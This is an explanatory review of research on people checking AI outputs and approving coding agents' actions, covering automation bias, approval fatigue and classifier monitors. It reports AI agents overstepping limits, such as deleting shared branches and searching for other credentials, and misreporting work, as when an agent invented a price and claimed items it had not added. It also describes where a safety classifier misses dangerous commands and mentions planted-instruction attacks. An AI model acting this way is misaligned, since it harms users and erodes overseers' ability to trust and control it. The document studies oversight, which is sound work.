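A shared queue works much better than separate ones. If 63 reviewers draw from one queue and the 10,000 cases arrive at random over eight hours, the average clearance time in the long run is under 10 minutes, even though the reviewers are busy 99% of the time. But the team has almost no spare capacity. If one reviewer is ill, the others can clear only 1,240 of the 1,250 cases that arrive each hour, and about 80 are left at the end of the day.

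### Delay, haste, sampling and more staff

An operator with more cases than its reviewers can handle can let cases wait, review them faster, review only some of them or hire more people. Letting cases wait doesn't necessarily change the share of errors that reviewers catch, but it works only for a temporary peak, because the backlog grows without limit if there are always too few reviewers. Waiting also suits loan applications better than brain scans, because a correct reading of a scan may come too late to help the patient.

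Reviewers catch fewer errors when they hurry. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which reviewers find the same share of the remaining errors in each additional minute. If they catch 60% of errors in 3 minutes, they catch 84% in 6, because in the second 3 minutes they find 60% of the remaining 40%. In one minute they catch only 26%. The table applies this model to the 200 daily errors.

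| Policy | Reviewers needed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, 3 minutes each | 63 | 120 |
| All cases, 1 minute each | 21 | 53 |
| A random third of cases, 3 minutes each | 21 | 40 |
| All cases, 6 minutes each | 125 | 168 |

On these figures, reviewing every file quickly catches more errors than reviewing a third of them carefully. But the curve assumes that reviewers can start finding errors at once. If they need a minute to open and read the file, one-minute reviews will catch almost nothing, and carefully reviewing a sample will catch more.

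Sampling a third of the cases leaves the catch rate at 60% for the cases reviewers see but cuts it to 20% overall. At the original false alarm rate of 5%, reviewers turn about 163 correct outputs into errors instead of 490. That leaves about 323 errors a day, fewer than with full review but more than with none. A random sample also lets the operator estimate the model's error rate, which can show when a rollback is needed.

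Doubling the staff to allow 6 minutes a case catches 48 more errors, or one for every 625 minutes of added work. New reviewers may also be less able than the existing ones, especially if the job requires experience that automation has made harder to get.

Haste is most dangerous when reviewers overestimate the model's accuracy. In Lijo's model, if finding an existing error takes 5 minutes on average, a worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value can save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs containing nine figures. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test didn't involve people, who may respond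 less sharply to a stated error rate.

Some models may be good enough for reviewers to stop checking. In Lijo's example, an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes, and one that a reviewer catches takes 10 minutes to repair. Checking is then no longer worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that a model has reached this level, an operator would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. For an error rate below 0.1%, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* puts the number at about 2,995, and higher if many of the documents come from the same supplier, since they are likely to share faults.

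## Experiments in which people check wrong predictions

Few operators know their reviewers' catch rate and false alarm rate, but experimenters can measure both. In most of the experiments described here, the researchers chose the answers themselves and told participants that a machine had produced them.

### Teachers and a plainly wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to check the marking of one exercise each. The exercise had five answers, and a list showed which were right. Every teacher saw a mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version the student had four right answers and deserved 8, and in the lenient version the student had one right answer and deserved 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithm had. All the teachers then entered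 the mark they thought the work deserved.

The study measured the gap between the teacher's mark and the deserved one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points. On harsh marks, the average gap was 1.39 points under the colleague label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of only 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other traits, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label (95% interval about 8% to 36%).

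On lenient marks, the average gap was 1.93 points under the colleague's label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. The interval also includes an effect as large as the one on harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, they found that the effect of the label depended on whether the marks were too harsh or too lenient.

Teachers also did badly when they thought a colleague had given the mark. The average gap between their mark and the deserved one was nearly half of the original 3-point error on harsh marks and nearly two thirds of it on lenient ones, although the list gave them everything they needed. Several wrote that they allow for illness, learning difficulties or a student's family circumstances, so they may not have treated a count of right answers as final. The effect of the AI label remained when the researchers moved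 the deserved mark by a point in either direction.

The label most clearly affected teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences are uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the main result by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Teachers rated the marker's ability only after entering their own mark, and on average they rated the algorithm below the colleague in both versions. They were also slightly unwilling, on average, to let AI grade students at all, so people can evidently defer to a system without liking it.

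### Heart sounds and an AI that stops working

Each teacher saw only one mark, so could not learn whether the marker was reliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a system getting worse. The 48 participants were 30 doctors, mostly residents, and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI.

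The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had set its answers to be right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong on every sound in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Guessing would have caught 50%. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a change.

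Someone judging independently would have had strong evidence of the failure. For example, a doctor who classifies 80% of sounds correctly without help, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI on two or three of the first ten sounds and on eight of the last ten. A doctor who relies on the AI's answer disagrees with it less often, and so has less reason to suspect that it is failing.

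Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Researchers had proposed this to protect against automation bias, because it makes people look for evidence first. It did not help here. In the last block, the people who judged first caught 52% of the errors, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. With 24 people in each group, the difference is less than two standard errors, so this is only weak evidence that judging first makes people miss more errors.

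Among people who judged first, the accuracy of unaided answers did not fall significantly from block to block, which shows that the later sounds had not become harder. From the second block on, unaided answers were more accurate than answers given with the AI's help. Yet people's confidence in their first answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves. That would be the strong form of automation bias, in which people weigh the evidence and follow the system anyway.

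AI can also raise a reviewer's confidence without good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital that sends only low-confidence cases to a second reader could therefore miss cases in which the first reader's confidence came from the AI.

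### Figures from emissions reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Workers saw each figure with its table and either accepted the figure or marked it as wrong. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong, counted towards the results.

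The researchers expected the first three figures to affect how people treated the rest, but workers whose first three figures were all wrong did about as well on the other seven as those whose first three were all correct. This may be partly because workers who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference either.

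The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number, such as by confusing two digits, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions printed below the table. One correct figure looked wrong to anybody who didn't know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and 79% of workers wrongly flagged it as an error.

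Some workers had to type in the right number whenever they rejected the AI's. As the researchers predicted, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the other workers, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who was in each group. The extra work seems to have made people demand more evidence before objecting, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

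A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed it less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic traits did.

Whether sceptics make better reviewers depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a trusting reviewer catches 60% of wrong figures and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones, while a sceptic catches 70% and wrongly flags 25%. If four in every seven figures are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic handles 72% of figures correctly and the trusting reviewer 69%. If only 2% are wrong, the sceptic handles 75% correctly and the trusting reviewer 80%.

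The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate than they would have been reading the tables alone.

### Wrong advice in medicine and hiring

Doctors followed wrong advice from computers long before today's AI. In a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of wrong advice on mammograms.

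The best-known later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), also used mammograms. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 scans on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each scan. Its first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The last column of the table applies the break-even rule for review to these results. It gives the share of suggestions that would have to be wrong before the radiologists corrected more ratings than they spoiled.

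| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | AI error rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Even the most experienced group would have improved on the AI only if it was wrong on more than about a quarter of scans. This calculation understates the radiologists' performance, because it counts a rating one step off as no better than a missed cancer. The fall in accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers may also overstate the harm of wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, and the right ones may have raised accuracy above what the readers would have achieved alone.

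*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals. The radiologists used a simulated product whose first ten answers served to establish its credibility, and its later error rate was high.

Experience gave fuller protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to rule out a moderate effect on very experienced readers.

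*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians both with and without AI, which the mammogram study did not do. Clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of fictional patients and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with an AI's predictions, some of which came from deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models relied on irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80.

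Clinicians diagnosed patients correctly 73% of the time on their own, 75.9% with an ordinary model and 61.7% with a biased one, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. The biased predictions also reduced the share of correct treatment choices from 70.3% to 55.1%. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used hardly reduced the effect of the bias.

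Using the AI led to a gain of 2.9 points with the ordinary model and a loss of 11.3 points with the biased one, so the two effects would cancel out if about one prediction in five came from a biased model. That estimate assumes that clinicians would react to a rare bias as they did to a frequent one. Clinicians also always saw the two unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

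In a hiring experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose between candidates without suggestions. When a simulated AI made severely biased recommendations, they followed its picks about 90% of the time. Any one of those picks might look reasonable to a recruiter, and the bias would become clear only to someone who compared many of them.

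People can go wrong even on easy tasks. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports one in which people classified patterns by their proportions of dark and light cells. Participants with a biased AI made errors on the mixture for which its advice was misleading, but almost none on the other mixtures.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments built around wrong advice can show that review fails, but not whether people improve on an AI across all its answers. Testing that requires comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that tested all three. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

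Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of participants' results. A positive value means people and AI together did better than the alternative.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
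| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |

The gain over people alone can mislead an operator who has a working model, because adding reviewers makes the results worse if the model would have done better without them. The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons and could be due to chance, although it differs reliably from the result for decisions. Approving or rejecting a model's output is a decision between fixed options, so the less favourable figure for decisions applies.

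Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate that relative skill matters with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, though Vaccaro and colleagues did not test this in their meta-analysis.

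An overall accuracy figure does not show what share of the AI's errors people caught. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI was wrong on 27, and people with its help were wrong on 31. They could have corrected 3 of its errors and changed 7 of its right answers to wrong ones, or corrected 13 and spoiled 17. A manager would want to know whether people seldom intervened or intervened often but badly.

The results of the 106 experiments also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The experiments are also dated, because models have improved a great deal since June 2023. AI probably now outperforms people at more tasks, and human involvement tended to lower performance when the AI was the stronger of the two. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier face-matching experiments and reports that people with an AI's help did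 not exceed the AI's own accuracy in any of them.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the meta-analysis is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten papers included feedback.

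Berger and colleagues' reanalysis compared people working with a model against whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was +0.12 in studies that gave feedback and −0.17 in studies that did not, and neither figure clearly differs from zero. None of the studies varied the feedback, so those that gave it may have done better for other reasons. They therefore call for experiments that give feedback to some participants and withhold it from others.

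Even if feedback helps, many reviewers, such as loan officers, get it late or not at all, so experiments without feedback may be more realistic for their work. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so feedback alone may not be enough.

### Reviewers who reject right answers

Studies of automation bias focus on people who follow wrong advice, but their results also include many cases of people rejecting right advice. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right on nine sounds out of ten and participants were right on about eight. Participants must therefore have rejected about 10% of the AI's right answers if they never caught its one error, and about 21% if they always caught it. The radiologists in the mammogram study did not follow right suggestions about a fifth of the time.

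If all errors count equally, the break-even rule implies that such rates would make review harmful for a model that is wrong on 2% of cases. Reviewers at work may do better when they have information that these participants lacked. For example, a doctor at a bedside can order another test.

Reviewers were more useful when the AI was failing. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the AI alone would have misclassified all ten sounds, while participants misclassified about four, even though few of them reported noticing that the system had changed. But they would have done better without the AI, so a hospital that knew of such a failure should switch it off.

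People can therefore trust an AI too much and too little within the same hour. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical makes sense only if they can direct the extra scepticism at the AI's wrong answers. Otherwise they catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

### How an experiment's design affects the catch rate

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, which are more likely to occur in hard cases. Schlicker and colleagues edited the AI's answers by hand and chose sounds of similar difficulty for every block, so people could catch a smaller share of errors in a hospital than in the experiment. Beck and colleagues reduced this problem by copying the kinds of error that language models had made on tables like those in their study. Goulas and colleagues checked that their wrong marks resembled mistakes by ChatGPT-4o.

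Errors are also much more frequent in these experiments than in most workplaces. At a 2% error rate, a radiologist would have to read 600 scans to see the 12 wrong suggestions that Dratsch and colleagues put into 40. Because of the low-prevalence effect, reviewers at work will therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors than participants did. A reviewer who has seen months of right answers may also trust the system more than a participant who has seen ten.

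The effect of low stakes is harder to predict. The Greek teachers' marks did not affect any student's grade, and completing the survey earned a charity €0.50 regardless of how well they marked. Real consequences might make people check more carefully, or they might make people defer to the AI if they expected more blame for wrongly overruling it than for agreeing with it. The bonus in the emissions study made little difference, but it was at most £0.75.

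People probably did better in these experiments than they would in ordinary practice, because they had more time and less work. Participants could replay the heart sounds as often as they liked, and nobody was waiting for a result. The workers who checked emissions figures had only ten tables, and Beck and colleagues note that such a short task may not show the effects of tiredness. Goulas and colleagues, however, write that pressure and ambiguity could either increase reliance on the AI or prompt people to judge more independently.

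Most studies are also small and use a narrow range of tasks. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 45 medical experiments that met its criteria, with a median of 86 participants. It excluded another 222 for having too few participants. Of the 45, 29 used images or video. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given deliberately wrong AI suggestions to people performing live ultrasound scans, so advice for them has to rely on studies of mammography, chest X-rays and pathology.

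Even within one experiment, the catch rate can vary too much between types of error for a single number to be useful. The same online workers caught 82% of garbled numbers but 31% of errors that required them to apply a definition. If a software update fixed most of the garbled numbers, the overall catch rate would fall even if the workers checked just as well, because a larger share of the remaining errors would be the harder kind.

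To get a usable estimate of the catch rate, an operator has to test its own reviewers on its own model's mistakes. A lender could take old applications on which it knows the model was wrong, mix them into the officers' normal work and remove them before any decision goes out. If one case in 50 is a test and each officer reviews 160 cases a day, ten officers will see about 32 tests a day. A rough estimate requires about 92 wrong outputs, so the officers would need three days. The tests would leave out most of the applicants whom the model wrongly declined, because the lender can't identify them.

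## Experiments in which people approve an AI agent's actions

The teachers and radiologists in the earlier experiments judged an AI's answers. A person who supervises an AI agent also has to judge its actions, such as deleting a folder or sending a file to another company, and an approved action can cause damage within seconds. The largest experiment on this kind of approval used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

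### How a coding agent asks permission

While working on a task such as fixing a failing test, Claude Code may read files, edit them or run commands in the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* explains when the user must approve such actions. In Manual mode, the agent can read files in the project folder freely, but it needs approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user sees the text of the proposed command and approves or rejects it. They can also choose to allow commands of that kind without further prompts.

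Most commands are harmless, but Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes some that weren't. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching settings and configuration files for other credentials, which might have been meant for a different task. Both agents were pursuing the user's task but exceeded what the user had authorised. Commands can also be dangerous because the agent has misunderstood what they affect, or because an attacker has planted instructions in a web page or file that it read.

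In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a bad action approved. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first one blocked. On 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

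### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people with the classifier. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

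The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that the tester blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
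|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. If the tester's and classifier's misses had been independent, together they would have stopped 90.5%, or about ten more commands.

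Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of the ones it allowed. At their average rate they would have caught about 16 of those 116, and chance does not easily explain the difference. This pattern is to be expected when two checkers find the same cases hard. The calculation also assumes that people would check as carefully with a classifier behind them as they did without one, and they may well check less carefully.

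Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation and fits the laboratory findings on rare targets. But the post doesn't state whether the software planted the command at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

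Testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so getting tired of prompts can't explain most of these approvals. Some testers may not have understood the command, and some may have approved it without reading because nothing of theirs was at risk. The remedy depends on the cause, since a shorter session wouldn't help someone who can't tell what a command does.

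### What the catch rates leave out

The experiment measured what happened to dangerous commands but reported no false alarm rate for the testers, so it can't show whether their few rejections were careful judgements or occasional random clicks. The nearest figure for the classifier is the 0.4% from March, which comes from an earlier version and different users.

Suppose dangerous commands are rare, say one in 10,000, and a person takes five seconds to read each prompt. Reading 10,000 prompts would take about 14 hours, so a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would stop about one for every 100 hours of reading. The classifier would wrongly block about 45 harmless commands for each dangerous one it stopped, which is tolerable as long as the agent can usually find another way to do its task.

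Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want a favourable result, since fewer interruptions let customers run the agent for longer. It also designed the experiment, chose the commands and built the classifier that won. Modest bias in the choice of commands could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but other commands could change the exact figures considerably.

The classifier's miss rate varies from test to test. It missed 11% of the commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic reports that it missed 7% of these after engineers strengthened it. The March version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

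Those 52 cases are probably more like ordinary accidents than a planted command is. According to Anthropic, in most of the misses that engineers examined, the classifier had detected the dangerous step but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. The tester study could hardly measure this advantage, since a clearly dangerous command is dangerous whatever the user intended, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. A programmer who reads every command on a familiar project might do much better than 13.6%. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still recommended that people review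 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What users do with real prompts

According to Anthropic's figures from August, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. In March, the company put the share at 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected all the dangerous commands and no others would reject 0.1%. Users reject 3%, so at least 29 of every 30 commands they reject would be harmless. Many of those rejections may still be sensible, since a harmless command can be the wrong way to do the job.

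The contrast with plans is more informative, but it has several possible causes. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before the work starts and contains choices the user has opinions about, whereas a shell command can be a line of symbols that interrupts someone busy with something else. Users may also reject more plans because more plans are wrong. The records show that users do not approve everything Claude Code proposes, which suggests that asking about larger decisions might use their attention better. They don't show how many bad plans users approve.

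Users have also removed many prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. An organisation that relies on its programmers to approve each action may therefore have far less review than it supposes, though colleagues may still check the finished code before release.

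Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It rated the severity of actions from 0, for an action the user could fully reverse, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

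This evidence from real projects supports the experiment, but programmers chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer habits or less delicate work. The shares also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of them harmful, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones. The shares would be 6% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Rates among all sessions would avoid this problem, but Anthropic's post gives only the rates among flagged ones.

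### A browser game with many dangerous commands

People catch many more dangerous commands when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed a browser game in which the player approves or rejects a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats.

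Players caught about 66% of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew that their task was to spot them. The testers saw only one dangerous command per session, while they were working on something else. Rarity probably explains part of the gap, though the people, the commands and the time pressure also differed. The testers' situation is closer to that of a programmer at work, since real threats are rare, as Wauters acknowledges.

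The game's 37 threats are more useful for comparing kinds of danger with each other.

| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a package with a misspelt name | 33.4% |
| Reading what the task doesn't need | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

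Players most often missed "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. "npm run" starts a script stored in one of the project's files, so the command shows little of what will happen. The game did show the script in a log above the prompt, including the part that sent data to an outside address. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code.

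Players also rejected safe commands that looked alarming. They blocked, 45% of the time, a command that starts with the same letters as one that erases a whole disk but only deletes a project's build output, which the next build would recreate. Players seem to have relied heavily on how a command looked, which works against crude accidents but not against an attack hidden behind a familiar name.

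Reading an approval prompt more closely helps only if the prompt contains the relevant facts. In Claude Code's "acceptEdits" mode, the agent can change project files without asking and then request permission for a routine command that runs them. A user who approves the command may never have seen the change that made it dangerous. Anthropic instructs its classifier to evaluate what a command will run, including any script that the agent wrote earlier. The classifier's input includes the agent's earlier commands, which a user would have to scroll back to find.

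Of the players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt. The game's answers were sometimes disputable. It counted opening a personal settings file as a threat, and 45.9% of players approved it, but the command is harmless for a programmer who keeps no passwords in that file. Wauters points out that the risk depends on a set-up the agent can't see. A user who knows their own machine can judge such a command better than a stranger in a game or a classifier can.

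### Checking an agent's finished work

A user can let the agent finish and then check the result, instead of approving each step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this, each with 12 technology workers, at Microsoft and the University of Washington. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. It displays its plan, screenshots, every action and summaries of groups of actions.

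In the first study, participants worked with the agent on three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the basket held only two.

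The second study tried three shorter ways to present a finished task. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, the worst result, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the best. Each display came with its own three tasks, so part of the difference may be due to the tasks, but the reasons participants gave support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's plan more clearly than it shows mistakes in carrying out the plan, such as reading the wrong line of a web page.

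For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features in one display. It listed requirements and assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked every item to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary display | New display |
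|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when a participant rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when a participant accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster at recognising errors but hardly changed how often they were right, with 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. In a study this small, that difference is compatible with either a real improvement or none. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is more worrying, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer is less likely to check it again. The estimate of that rise is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that starts just above zero.

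The tick marks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote the labels by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A real product that built its checklist from the agent's records would have the same weakness. The participants could also open the websites, and many did the task again themselves. That would have reduced the difference in results between the two displays, and it is more work than most people would do for an everyday errand.

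### Judgement calls without a right answer

Permission prompts make the agent's proposal visible, but an agent can also influence work through advice that the user adopts along the way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this influence with 50 professional analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what.

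Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much a voluntary advice service had raised the farms' productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or close it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists four choices of method in the analysis for which experts could defend either option. Analysts had to choose whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use to compare farms, whether to assess all the members or only the enrolled farms, and whether to count each farm equally or by how much it produced. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions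 to argue honestly for that option and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four choices of method, the analysts took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the effect as 72 percentage points: the 86% who chose an option when the agent favoured it minus the 14% who chose it when the agent favoured the other. The result would be the same if the coin flip had decided 72% of the choices and matched the analyst's own preference in half of the rest.

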